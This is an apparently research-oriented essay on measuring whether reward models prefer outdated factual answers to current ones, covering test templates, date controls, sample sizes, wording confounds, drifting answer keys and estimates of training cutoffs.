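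Losing nominees make good never-true answers because they are games of the same kind and year. Krakel Orakel, for example, lost to Bomb Busters in 2025 and also has a two-word name. Winners of the jury's other prizes are a poor choice. Rebirth won the 2026 Kennerspiel des Jahres, the jury's prize for games for more experienced players, so a reward model might score it highly because the two prizes are similar rather than because the game's name is familiar.

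FreshQA's answer, "Dorfromantik won the 2023 Spiel des Jahres", would make a bad outdated response because it is still true. The template has to make a claim about what is true on the evaluation date, such as "The most recent winner of the Spiel des Jahres is ___." The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Name in the template | Type of answer on 7 October 2026 | Invented score |
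|---|---|---:|
| JinxO | Current | 2.1 |
| Bomb Busters | Outdated | 2.9 |
| Krakel Orakel | Never true | 0.4 |

The reward margin is 2.1 − 2.9 = −0.8. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(current preferred to outdated) = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31.

The reward model predicts that 31% of readers would choose the current answer over the outdated one. Because the margin is negative, the pair counts towards the outdated-preference rate. A margin of −0.01 counts as much as a margin of −3, so a tester should report the spread of the margins along with the rate.

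The current answer has two names, which complicates even this simple case. The award's website gives the German name first and the English one in brackets, while BoardGameWire's *JinxO wins 2026 Spiel des Jahres* (2026), in the English-language trade press, uses only JinxO. If the template contained "Dito! (JinxO)", the current response would have brackets and an exclamation mark that the others lack. The tester could score each name separately, but should then decide in advance which score counts. Keeping the higher score would give the current answer two chances to win and the outdated answer only one.

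### What the order of the three scores says about the cause

The never-true answer helps show whether the reward model has failed to learn the new fact or has learned it but still scores the old answer higher. In the invented example, JinxO scores 1.7 points above Krakel Orakel, which suggests the reward model associates JinxO with the prize.

| Order of scores, highest first | Likely explanation | Useful next check |
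|---|---|---|
| Current, outdated, never-true | The reward model holds the new fact and favours it | The date control |
| Current, never-true, outdated | It favours the new fact and may penalise the old one | The date control |
| Outdated, current, never-true | It holds the new fact but favours the old one | The same question with the year of the award added |
| Outdated, then current and never-true at about the same level | It lacks the new fact | A reward model with a newer base model |
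| Never-true first | It holds neither fact, or it responds to fame or wording | Other never-true answers and another template |

One question is weak evidence for any of these explanations. A reward model that lacks the new fact will still score the current answer above a never-true one about half the time, by chance. The order becomes more informative over many questions. Take all the questions for which the outdated answer came first, and let s be the share of them in which the current answer beat the never-true one. Let k be the share in which the reward model really holds the new fact. If the current answer always beats the never-true one when the reward model holds the fact, and half the time when it doesn't, then

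s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1.

Suppose the outdated answer scored highest for 60 questions, and the current answer beat the never-true one in 42 of them. Then s is 0.70 and k is 0.40, so the reward model had probably learned the new fact for about 24 of the questions and not for the other 36. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for k with 60 questions runs from about 0.17 to 0.63. Adding more never-true answers makes each question more informative. With nine of them, if the reward model has not learned to connect the current answer with the prize, that answer has a one in ten chance of beating them all.

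The calculation assumes a reward model that lacked the new fact would score the current and never-true names equally. This may not hold for Krakel Orakel, because the training data of a base model with data up to early 2026 could have included a good deal about the 2025 nominees and very little about JinxO. Cozy Sticker Ville, a losing nominee from 2026, is a fairer comparison for JinxO, while Krakel Orakel is a fairer one for Bomb Busters. Using both requires only one extra score per question.

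Another, more direct check is to ask "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres in 2026?" and score the same responses in a template that fits the question. If JinxO scores highest here but Bomb Busters scores highest when the question asks for the latest winner, the reward model has the new fact and fails to apply it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* applied a similar filter to language models.

Before filtering, the outdated-preference rate over all 8,746 changes was between 53% and 54% in each of the four language models, so the rate alone couldn't distinguish them. Between 28% and 66% of the changes passed the filter, depending on the model, and at most about a tenth of those showed a preference for the old name that a date could reverse. Reporting only the unfiltered rate for a reward model would mix facts the model lacks with facts it has but ranks second, and the two need different remedies.

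### Changing only the date

In the date control, JinxO should lose to Bomb Busters, because on 1 March 2026 it had not yet won. Write m(t) for the reward margin when the question gives t as the evaluation date, always subtracting the score of the older answer from the score of the newer one. The reversal rate is then

the share of questions with m(date after the change) > 0 and m(date before the change) < 0.

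A constant added to every score for one prompt cancels out of that prompt's margin, so a tester can compare the two margins even though the prompts have different dates.

Suppose that on the March date the invented reward model scores JinxO at 1.6 and Bomb Busters at 3.0. The margin is −1.4, compared with −0.8 on the October date. Changing the date moved the margin 0.6 points in the right direction, but Bomb Busters scored higher both times, so the question doesn't count towards the reversal rate. A tester should also report the average movement, since it can reveal a sensitivity to dates that is too small to change the ranking.

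A reward model that ignores the date has a reversal rate of zero, regardless of what it has learned about board games. If it always favours the newer answer, its outdated-preference rate is also zero, so it would look perfect without the date control. A model that ranks the answers at random has a reversal rate of about 25%, because a reversal requires two correct rankings.

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to grade a language model's written answers. The paper tested ways of giving a model facts that change, such as a user who prefers Boston and later Seattle, and counted a pair only if the model answered correctly for dates both before and after the update. In one comparison, with the full dated history in the prompt, the model was right 87% of the time for dates after the update but only 31% for dates before it, and it got both right in 25%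 of pairs. Removing the records written after the date in question raised the share with both right to 89%. The model had mostly been choosing the latest entry, which a test with only current dates would have scored as correct.

A reversal in the scores doesn't guarantee a reversal in what a chatbot writes. Siavoshian and colleagues also stored the facts in small sets of added weights. On 100 updates, one version of this method gave the newer answer a higher probability after the update in 95% of cases, and the older answer a higher probability before it in 99%. Those tests used times that had appeared in training. In a later test with written answers and an interval the researchers had kept out of training, two versions of the method got none of 62 pairs right. The tests differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model's ranking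 determines which answer is chosen, but the effect on a chatbot trained with the scores would need a separate test.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* uses a similar measure, the applicability gap, which is how often a model gives the old answer while that answer is valid minus how often it gives it afterwards. The gap is easy to calculate for a reward model but is less strict than the reversal rate. If the older answer comes first in 90% of questions before the change and in 60% after it, the gap is 30 points, but the reversal rate could be anywhere from 30% to 40%.

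A low reversal rate may mean only that the reward model handles dates badly. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, four language models read an old document and answered a question under two different evaluation dates, and changing only the date made little difference to their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was in prose or in a table. The smaller models improved less. A tester can apply the same test to a reward model by adding both winners and their announcement dates to the prompt. If the ranking then reverses correctly, the reward model can use dates, and its failure without the added information lies in its parametric knowledge or in how it applies that knowledge.

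### How many pairs the test needs

If a tester used only the 125 fast-changing questions in FreshQA's test set, an outdated-preference rate of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of 8.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. With 250 pairs, the margin would be about 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,070 pairs.

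The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable when the rate is close to zero. If a reward model never preferred the outdated answer in 125 pairs, the formula would give a margin of error of zero, which is too small. The Wilson interval, which *Stale-Document Poisoning* uses for its rates, would give a range of 0% to 3.0%. For five outdated preferences in 125 pairs, a rate of 4%, it gives 1.7% to 9.0%.

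Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both score the same pairs. Suppose reward model A prefers the outdated answer in 60 of 125 pairs (48%) and B in 48 (38.4%). If they had scored separate sets of questions, the 9.6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance. If they had instead scored the same pairs and disagreed on 28, with A preferring the outdated answer in 20 of these and B in the other 8, the margin of error would fall to about 8 points. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs where the models disagree, gives a probability of about 0.036 for a split at least that uneven if both models were equally likely to prefer the outdated answer.

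These calculations treat each pair as independent evidence, but pairs about the same fact, such as five templates for one award or five former coaches of one club, aren't independent. The tester can average the margins within each fact and count facts instead of pairs, or calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole facts. *Stale-Document Poisoning* similarly resampled whole benchmark items when it estimated the accuracy of its automatic grader.

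### Faults in the wording, and their remedies

Some evidence suggests that reward models favour familiar names, but it varies with the prompt. When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever, the effect of word frequency was significant in all ten of their reward models, but in only two after they controlled for how positive the words were. When they asked for the worst thing ever, the effect was significant in seven models before that adjustment and eight after.

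The results for factual questions, which come from language models, are also mixed. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* gave models the same multiple-choice questions with different wrong options. Fame made almost no difference to the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which was right 45.5% of the time when all the wrong options were more famous than the correct one and 44.9% when all were less famous. The researchers suggest that a very famous name can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question. Two commercial models were less accurate with more famous wrong options than with less famous ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 67.3% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64.6% to 55.4%. A former coach or prize-winner is closely related to the question, so the outdated answers in these pairs are probably among the harder famous names to rule out.

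The same study measured fame by Wikipedia page views, which correlated fairly well (0.70 on average) with signs of familiarity inside the models. A tester can use page views to choose never-true answers that match the outdated answer, preferably with figures from before the reward model's cutoff, because a new appointment will itself attract readers. Some pairs should also have a successor who was already more famous than the person they replaced. With enough pairs, the tester can fit a line,

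margin = a + b × [log(views of current answer) − log(views of outdated answer)],

in which a estimates the margin for two equally famous names. If a is still negative, fame as measured by page views doesn't account for the whole preference.

Another control is to score the same responses with two reward models, one with a base model whose cutoff is before the change and one with a base model whose cutoff is after it. Because the names and wording are identical, a difference between their scores is more likely to come from what the base models learned. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* similarly compares language models with different cutoffs, using the same entities throughout.

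**The newer answer can easily be longer**, because a writer who knows that a fact has changed tends to explain the change ("Luis Enrique, who took over in..."). The extra words can raise or lower the score, depending on the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the preference for length to the training data. People comparing responses tend to choose the longer one, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

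Matching the responses is better than correcting their scores for length afterwards. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work on two corrections, one that balanced length in the training data and one that separated length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. Failures more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer response. Studies of language models can divide an answer's log probability by its number of tokens, as *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* did, but a scalar reward model gives one number for the whole response, so there is no equivalent division. Names will still differ a little in length, so the tester should check whether the margin changes with that difference.

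Small differences in format can also change the score. For the question about the greatest thing ever, one of Christian and colleagues' reward models scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "love" at 4.34. In the capital-of-Italy test from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the score fell during the filler words "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome". The current and outdated responses should therefore have the same words before the answer and only a full stop after it.

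**One response has a hedge or a date.** *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured responses that stated high confidence, though by different amounts. Fein and colleagues say a plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one. But all five of their reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

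The invented example shows how much a mismatch can distort the comparison. Suppose that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers the score of the JinxO response from 2.1 to 1.2 and that of the Bomb Busters response from 2.9 to 1.9.

| Current response | Outdated response | Margin |
|---|---|---:|
| Plain (2.1) | Plain (2.9) | −0.8 |
| Hedged (1.2) | Hedged (1.9) | −0.7 |
| Hedged (1.2) | Plain (2.9) | −1.7 |
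| Plain (2.1) | Hedged (1.9) | +0.2 |

In every matched pair, the reward model prefers the outdated answer by about three-quarters of a point. Adding a hedge to only the current response more than doubles the apparent preference, and adding one to only the outdated response reverses it. The simplest remedy is to leave out hedges and dates. A tester who wants to include them can write both responses in every style and compare only those with matching styles. This is similar to how RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, crosses styles.

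Using several templates also guards against a result that depends on one phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) combined questions about the capitals of countries with 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's", to test a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Fein and colleagues later included that model among their five. Five or six templates would probably be enough for a test of outdated answers, provided the tester uses every template for every answer.

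The main pairs should use the present tense and no date, so that the outdated response makes a false claim. With a date, the outdated response can be true but unhelpful. For example, "As of 2023, the most recent winner of the Spiel des Jahres was Dorfromantik" is true, but it doesn't answer a question asked in October 2026. A reward model that scores it well may be rewarding honesty about the limits of the answer, so it would be unfair to count that as a preference for an outdated fact. Responses that begin "As of 2023" are common enough in chatbots to be worth testing, but in a separate group with a separate rate.

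If the prompt asks only "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?", the reward model can't tell whether the conversation took place in 2023 or 2026, and Dorfromantik is a reasonable answer if it was 2023. Stating the evaluation date in the question removes this ambiguity, so a preference for the outdated answer is then clearly wrong. The undated version is still worth running as a second condition, because people seldom begin a question with the date and a reward model in actual use will mostly score prompts without one. The undated results therefore show what is likely to happen in training.

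The plain and dated versions of a prompt should differ only in the date. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* used "Who is" in its plain prompt and "As of [date], who was" in its dated one, so either the date or the change of tense could have changed the answer. Putting "Today is 7 October 2026." before the question adds a date without changing the question's wording.

The question shouldn't mention any of the candidate answers either. Fein and colleagues took questions that their reward models ranked correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models preferred the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Asking "Is Bomb Busters still the latest winner?" would partly measure this tendency to agree with the user.

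If a tester collects outdated responses from an old chatbot and current ones from a new chatbot, the test could end up comparing two writing styles. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between a reward model's scores and how typical a response was of a particular language model, averaging about 0.1 but reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Templates avoid this problem, but they produce plainer sentences than most chatbot responses. *RewardBench 2* compares errors that models make naturally with errors that researchers induce, and a test for outdated answers could do something similar. The tester would take a real response containing the outdated name and change only that name and any details that depend on it, such as the designer of the game or the year of the award. Leaving those details unchanged would introduce a new error.

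## Keeping the answer key and the dates correct

An answer key that is correct when written can be wrong a year later. SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, but by 2025 the answer was India. If a tester treats China as the current answer and pairs it with a chatbot's answer of India, the labels are reversed, and the test penalises a reward model for preferring the correct answer.

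### How far five benchmarks had drifted

*When Benchmarks Age* (October 2025) measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs in five factuality benchmarks. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. A program then searched Wikipedia for the current answer and, if that failed, the wider web. All searches ran on 18 and 19 July 2025. Eight language models also answered the questions, and a language model judged which answers matched.

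The study defines three measures, each calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions for which the benchmark's answer differs from the retrieved one.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which a model gives the retrieved answer and the benchmark marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of a model's answers that match the retrieved answer minus the share that match the benchmark's. A positive gap means the model agrees with the present more often than with the benchmark.

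| Benchmark and release date | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, eight models | Alignment gap, eight models (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA, July 2017 | 2.2% of 11,313 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% | −3.6 to +8.4 |
| BoolQ, May 2019 | 13.8% of 3,270 | 63.8% (doubtful) | 7.6–17.1% | −12.4 to +4.9 |
| Natural Questions, July 2019 | 10.2% of 7,830 | 24.2% (doubtful) | 9.5–24.1% | −4.0 to +13.0 |
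| TruthfulQA, May 2022 | 19.6% of 817 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% | −7.5 to +15.6 |
| SelfAware, July 2023 | 11.2% of 2,475 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% | +1.4 to +15.9 |

Drift affects less than 1% of TriviaQA as a whole, because few of its questions are time-sensitive. A test for outdated answers uses only the time-sensitive ones, so the higher percentages apply here.

Two of the drift scores don't fit the study's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the retrieved answer 77.8% of the time and the benchmark's answer 73.3% of the time, which adds up to 151%. If the two answers differed on 63.8% of questions, a model could match both on only the other 36.2%, and the total could not exceed 136%. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so when the benchmark and the retrieved answer differ, a model must match exactly one of them. The drift score should therefore equal the share of questions on which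 a model matches exactly one, which is

2 × misleading rate − alignment gap.

For GPT-4o-mini this gives 2 × 17.1 − 4.4 ≈ 30%, and for the other seven models it gives between 26% and 28%. On Natural Questions a model may match neither answer, so the same formula gives only a minimum. For GPT-4o-mini that minimum is about 35%, well above the published 24.2%. Both doubtful scores match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same benchmark to two decimal places, so a copying error seems likely. Without BoolQ's 63.8%, the results show no clear link between a benchmark's age and its drift.

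The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the extraction and matching, with limited human checking. Annotators checked 150 decisions about which questions were time-sensitive and found 90% correct. They checked 105 retrieved answers and accepted 89.5%, with only moderate agreement among themselves. The matching step was 97% accurate. Retrieval errors can look like drift. If 10.5% of retrieved answers were wrong and each of these differed from the benchmark's, TriviaQA's true drift would be

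(37.1 − 10.5) / (100 − 10.5) ≈ 30%.

The retrieval prompt also told the model to accept evidence that was "not the most recent" if it allowed a reasonable answer, so some of the supposedly current answers may be outdated.

The study describes its check of retrieved answers both as a check that they reflected the evidence found and as a check that they were true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) treats these as separate criteria, since an answer can match its source and still be false. It recommends testing automatic labels against a small sample that people have labelled using the intended criterion. For an outdated-answer test, that criterion is whether the answer is true on the evaluation date.

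### What a wrong key does to the result

Let p be a reward model's true outdated-preference rate, and e the share of pairs with the current and outdated labels swapped. If the swaps are unrelated to the reward model's choices, the test reports

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e.

If 10% of the labels are swapped, a reward model that always picks the current answer will appear to prefer the outdated one in 10% of pairs. A reward model that actually prefers the outdated answer in 20% of pairs will appear to do so in 26%, so the measured gap between the two models is 16 points instead of 20. A tester who knows the fraction of swapped labels, e, can recover the true rate with (measured rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

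That correction fails when the errors cluster. In a stale key, the wrong labels cluster on the facts that changed most recently. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs have swapped labels because their facts changed after the tester last updated the key. An up-to-date reward model picks the right answer in every pair, but its reported rate is 10%. A reward model with older data picks the right answer in the 90 correctly labelled pairs and the old answer in the other 10. Those 10 old answers are also marked correct, so the older model's reported rate is 0% and it ranks first.

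An answer key can also become outdated without a swap, when both answers in a pair are no longer correct, as with Ronaldo's two former clubs in TempLAMA. The tester should update or remove such a pair.

Checking every pair by hand is slow, but disagreement among models can show where to look first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing on 114 models and seven benchmarks. For each question, they modelled the probability that a model agrees with the benchmark's label as

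c + (d − c) × σ( a × (θ − b) ),

where θ is the model's overall ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the rate of agreement at very low ability. The value d is the rate that agreement approaches as ability rises. They fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models tend to reject the label, which is a sign that the label is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out those with no clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled according to another language model, GPT-5.4. The method flagged about a tenth of the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, so the 10% in the example above is not far-fetched.

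This method can fail when facts change. If a fact changed after the cutoffs of all 114 models, the strong models would confidently agree on the old answer, and the method would flag a correct label. Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason for review, not as a new label.

### Estimating when a reward model's knowledge ends

The answer key gives the date of each change, but a tester also needs to know whether the reward model could have learned about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about old information, not to guarantee that a model has seen no later data. The published date may cover only the first stage of training, while preference data collected afterwards contains newer facts. For example, a version of GPT-4o said its cutoff was October 2023 and denied knowing of any meeting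 between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had seen data from after October, because the press was already discussing a visit that month and the model could have guessed the date.

Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its cutoff every day. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were also longer and its ratings differed, so the paper suggests that the service may have been running a different model or configuration under the same name. If that can happen, a tester who uses a hosted LLM judge can't assume that two runs a week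 apart used the same model. Running a judge from downloaded weights avoids this problem.

*LLMLagBench* estimates a model's cutoff from how well it answers questions about dated events. To build it, researchers at the University of Lodz in Poland sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, rejecting any whose answers people could have known before the news broke, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Each model answers every question and is instructed to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators.

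An algorithm called PELT then finds the dates at which the average score changes sharply. In its simplest form, it divides the questions into periods so as to minimise

Σ (score − average score in its period)² + penalty × number of breaks.

The penalty keeps the method from adding a break for every small fluctuation. For xAI's Grok-4, the average score was 1.67 until November 2024, the developer's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks. Its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff.

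*LLMLagBench* suggests that an early break like the one in February 2023 may mark the end of a training phase. However, seven models from six developers have a break in the same week of that month. Harder questions after that date, or web data the developers had in common, could explain the coincidence at least as well. So the last break is probably the better guide to when a model's knowledge ends.

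Even the last break shows what a model retained, which may be less than its training data contained but matters more for a test of outdated answers. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The estimates are March 2023 for the 8-billion version and September 2023 for the 70-billion version, perhaps because a small model retains less about events that few documents had yet covered.

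The grader can make mistakes too. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. When asked for the date of his death, a model with older data might answer "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025". The grader, DeepSeek-V3, could give this a high score because it sounds reasonable, even though it is outdated and contradicts the reference answer. Guessing also adds noise, since a model that guesses the winner of a tennis match will be right half the time. In one check, a model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff (7.9%), which was too few to hide the break.

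A scalar reward model can't take this test, because it doesn't write answers. The method in *Dated Data* doesn't work on it either, because that method needs word probabilities, which a scalar reward model no longer outputs. The simplest alternative is to apply either method to the language model from which developers built the reward model. A more direct method would be to have the reward model score a correct answer and a never-true answer to each of a set of questions about dated events, then group the results by the month of the event. The share of questions on which the correct answer scores higher should fall to about 50% for events after the reward model's knowledge ends. The tester would have to write the questions, since those in *LLMLagBench* are private.

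### Sorting the pairs by cutoff

A single rate for all pairs depends partly on how many of the facts changed after the reward model's cutoff. Suppose reward model A prefers the outdated answer in 10% of pairs whose fact changed before its cutoff and in 70% of those whose fact changed afterwards. With 200 pairs of the earlier kind and 100 of the later kind, its overall rate is

(20 + 70) / 300 = 30%.

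Reward model B has the same two rates but an earlier cutoff, so 100 of the same 300 pairs fall before it and 200 fall after. Its overall rate is (10 + 140) / 300 = 50%. B looks much worse, although only its cutoff differs. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

The boundary is rarely sharp, so a tester needs a middle group for changes that the reward model may or may not have learned about. This group can run from the base model's estimated cutoff to the reward model's release date. The end point must be the reward model's release date rather than the base model's, because the preference labels may be newer than the base model. For a reward model built on GPT-OSS-120B and released in January 2026, changes before the base model's estimated cutoff of September 2023 belong in the "before" group. Changes after January 2026 belong in the "after" group, because no training data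 could have contained them. Everything in between goes in the middle group and gets its own rate.

The same method works when a developer publishes no cutoff, which Paleka and colleagues say is true of some model families, including Mistral's. The release date is still a firm upper limit for a model with fixed weights, as long as no prompt or search tool supplies newer facts. If the tester can't estimate the lower limit, only the "after" group is safe to interpret. If a published cutoff is the tester's only estimate, Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of a few months after it.

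A model may not have learned about a change even if it happened before the cutoff. Asking the plain question again won't settle this, as *ViAdminShift* (2026) found with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. Most of the models that knew about the reform gave the old name by default but the new name when the question mentioned the reform, so a plain question alone would have classed them as outdated. For the "before" group, adding the year to the question, as in the Spiel des Jahres example, serves the same purpose as mentioning the reform.

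### Answers that return, late edits and disputed dates

Donald Trump left the US presidency in January 2021 and returned to it on 20 January 2025. If a tester in 2023 wrote a pair with Joe Biden as the current president and Trump as the outdated one, its labels became wrong when Trump returned. A reward model with data up to 2020 prefers Trump, so it looks up to date in 2026. An old model could look up to date for the same reason on the Emmy question from Vu and colleagues.

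A tester can find these cases by checking whether the current answer appears earlier in the question's history. If the earlier period falls within the reward model's training data, the tester can't use the pair to tell whether the model has learned the latest change, but can still use it in a date control. With an evaluation date in June 2023, the preferred answer should be Biden, and a reward model that has learned only about Trump's first term will get it wrong.

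Wikidata can be late in recording a change. Qian, Belyi and colleagues (2023), in *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs*, a paper from Apple, compared Wikidata with Wikipedia on facts drawn from questions to a virtual assistant. Wikidata was behind by 69 days on average, and by 85 days on a second set of facts that came from complaints on social media. If a head coach's entry were always 69 days late and the club changed coach every two years, the entry would be wrong for

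69 / 730 ≈ 9%

of the time. During those weeks, a tester who relied on Wikidata would pair the previous coach with the one before him, and both would be outdated. The real figure for coaches and heads of government may be lower, because the facts most often out of date in Apple's data included heights, populations and net worth. The comparison is also three years old. Even so, checking each supposedly current answer against Wikipedia or a news report is cheap protection.

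As with HoH's Wikipedia edits, a tester using Wikidata has to separate real changes from corrections. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) adds vandalism as a third kind of edit and provides a tool for querying Wikidata's full edit history. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) uses three clues to tell real changes from facts that editors merely added late. The first is whether the entry already seemed complete, since a new value is then more likely to reflect a change. The second is whether the edit was part of a bulk update, which suggests someone was filling in a backlog. The third is any date attached to the fact itself. Each clue has exceptions, so they are better for choosing which entries to check than for deciding the labels.

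Reliable sources sometimes give different dates because they describe different events. A club may announce a coach in May, sign the contract in June and give him charge of the team in July. The tester can record both the last day on which the old answer was clearly correct and the first day on which the new one clearly was. Any evaluation date between them is unsuitable. If the two dates are months apart, or the sources disagree about who holds the post, the tester should leave the question out.

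### Public pairs and later training data

Once a tester publishes the pairs, a developer may train a later reward model on them, deliberately or by accident. The reward model could then rank the published pairs correctly but do poorly on other facts that changed at the same time. If an answer has changed since publication, training on its pair would also teach the reward model to prefer an answer that is now outdated.

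Wrong labels can reveal this kind of contamination. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the labels on 78% of the questions their method had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. They haven't released the data, so outsiders can't check. The model could also have agreed with the labels without having seen them, if it was tuned too closely to popular benchmarks.

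*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) ran a related check on a test of word meanings. Correcting the public labels changed the answers to 211 questions. A model that had memorised the old labels should have scored worse on these questions after the correction, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain its score.

The check needs adjusting when facts change, because a reward model that prefers last year's answer may have memorised last year's key or may just have outdated knowledge, and both produce the same ranking. Corrected mistakes in the key separate these explanations better. If the first release listed an answer as current that was never true, and the tester later fixed it, a reward model is unlikely to prefer that answer unless its training data included the faulty key or the source of the mistake. A few such preferences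 wouldn't prove contamination, but they would justify comparing the model's results on published pairs with its results on similar pairs the tester kept private.

### A frozen release or a live one

A frozen release, with a fixed set of pairs and a date, lets researchers compare reward models tested months apart, but undated questions go stale and developers have time to train on the pairs. A live set avoids both problems for a while, but scores from March and October then come from different tests. Vu and colleagues recommend using the latest version of FreshQA as close to its release date as possible, which suits a test of current knowledge but makes it harder to compare results over time.

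Putting the evaluation date in the prompt removes much of the conflict. "Today is 7 October 2026. Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" will have the same answer in 2030, so a frozen key for that question needs changing only to correct errors. However, the July 2026 award, which came after the training cutoff of most reward models in use now, will predate the cutoff of those in use in 2028. By then the frozen set will have the same limitation that TempLAMA has today.

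The tester can freeze a dated release for comparisons and add a small set of new changes each quarter. Older reward models can then be rerun on the new pairs, which takes little compute for scalar models with downloadable weights. The tester would also keep every past key so that others can reproduce earlier results. The undated version of each question needs to be checked before every run, since its answer may have changed the week before. People can review a random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the rest. If they check 300 pairs and find none wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%, which is low enough to measure an outdated-preference rate of 5% or 10% but not one of 0.5%.

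## Direct tests of reward models on factual answers

A search on 5 December 2026 found no published test that gives reward models a current and an outdated answer to the same question. The search may have missed such a test, since it consisted of eight queries, seven of them to a preprint archive.

The closest studies compare old and new answers in systems other than reward models. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* compared them in language models. According to *ViAdminShift*, the EvolvingQA dataset scores both the outdated and updated answers to each changed fact and includes unchanged facts as controls, but it tests a language model, T5, during continued training on newer text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) concerns LLM judges and whether documents are current.

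*Supersede* (2026) comes closest to a reward that separates current from outdated answers, but its reward comes from a short program instead of a learned model. The program converts an answer to lower case, removes punctuation and searches for the current value. A match earns a reward of 1, and a match with a known superseded value triggers a penalty. Because the program has the answer key, its scores don't show what a learned reward model would prefer. The program could also penalize a correct answer such as "She moved from Boston to Seattle", which contains both the old and the new value.

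The published tests of reward models measure whether the model can tell a correct response from an incorrect one, but they don't record whether the incorrect response used to be correct.

### How RewardBench 2 tests facts

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including 475 in its factuality subset. The factuality prompts are questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Nine language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses, some normally and some under an added instruction to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then labelled each response accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the items where it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of the total. They also checked some examples themselves.

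A reward model gets an item right if it gives the accurate response the highest of the four scores, so guessing earns 25%. This makes the results hard to compare with an outdated-preference rate, which uses pairs. Among the leading scalar reward models in the paper, the best factuality score was 84.6%, so that model failed 15.4% of the items. In each failed item, it ranked at least one and at most three inaccurate responses above the accurate one. It therefore got somewhere between

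15.4% / 3 ≈ 5.1% and 15.4%

of the individual comparisons wrong. The model was Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with mislabelled questions led Land and Bikel to suspect that its training data overlapped with public benchmarks.

One of the paper's examples asks for the basic differences between Test and one-day cricket. One rejected response invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which was never a rule. Another claims that the one-day format has recently changed its name. A reward model could reject that response because it distrusts any claim of a recent change, but it would then also tend to reject a correct answer saying that a club had changed its coach.

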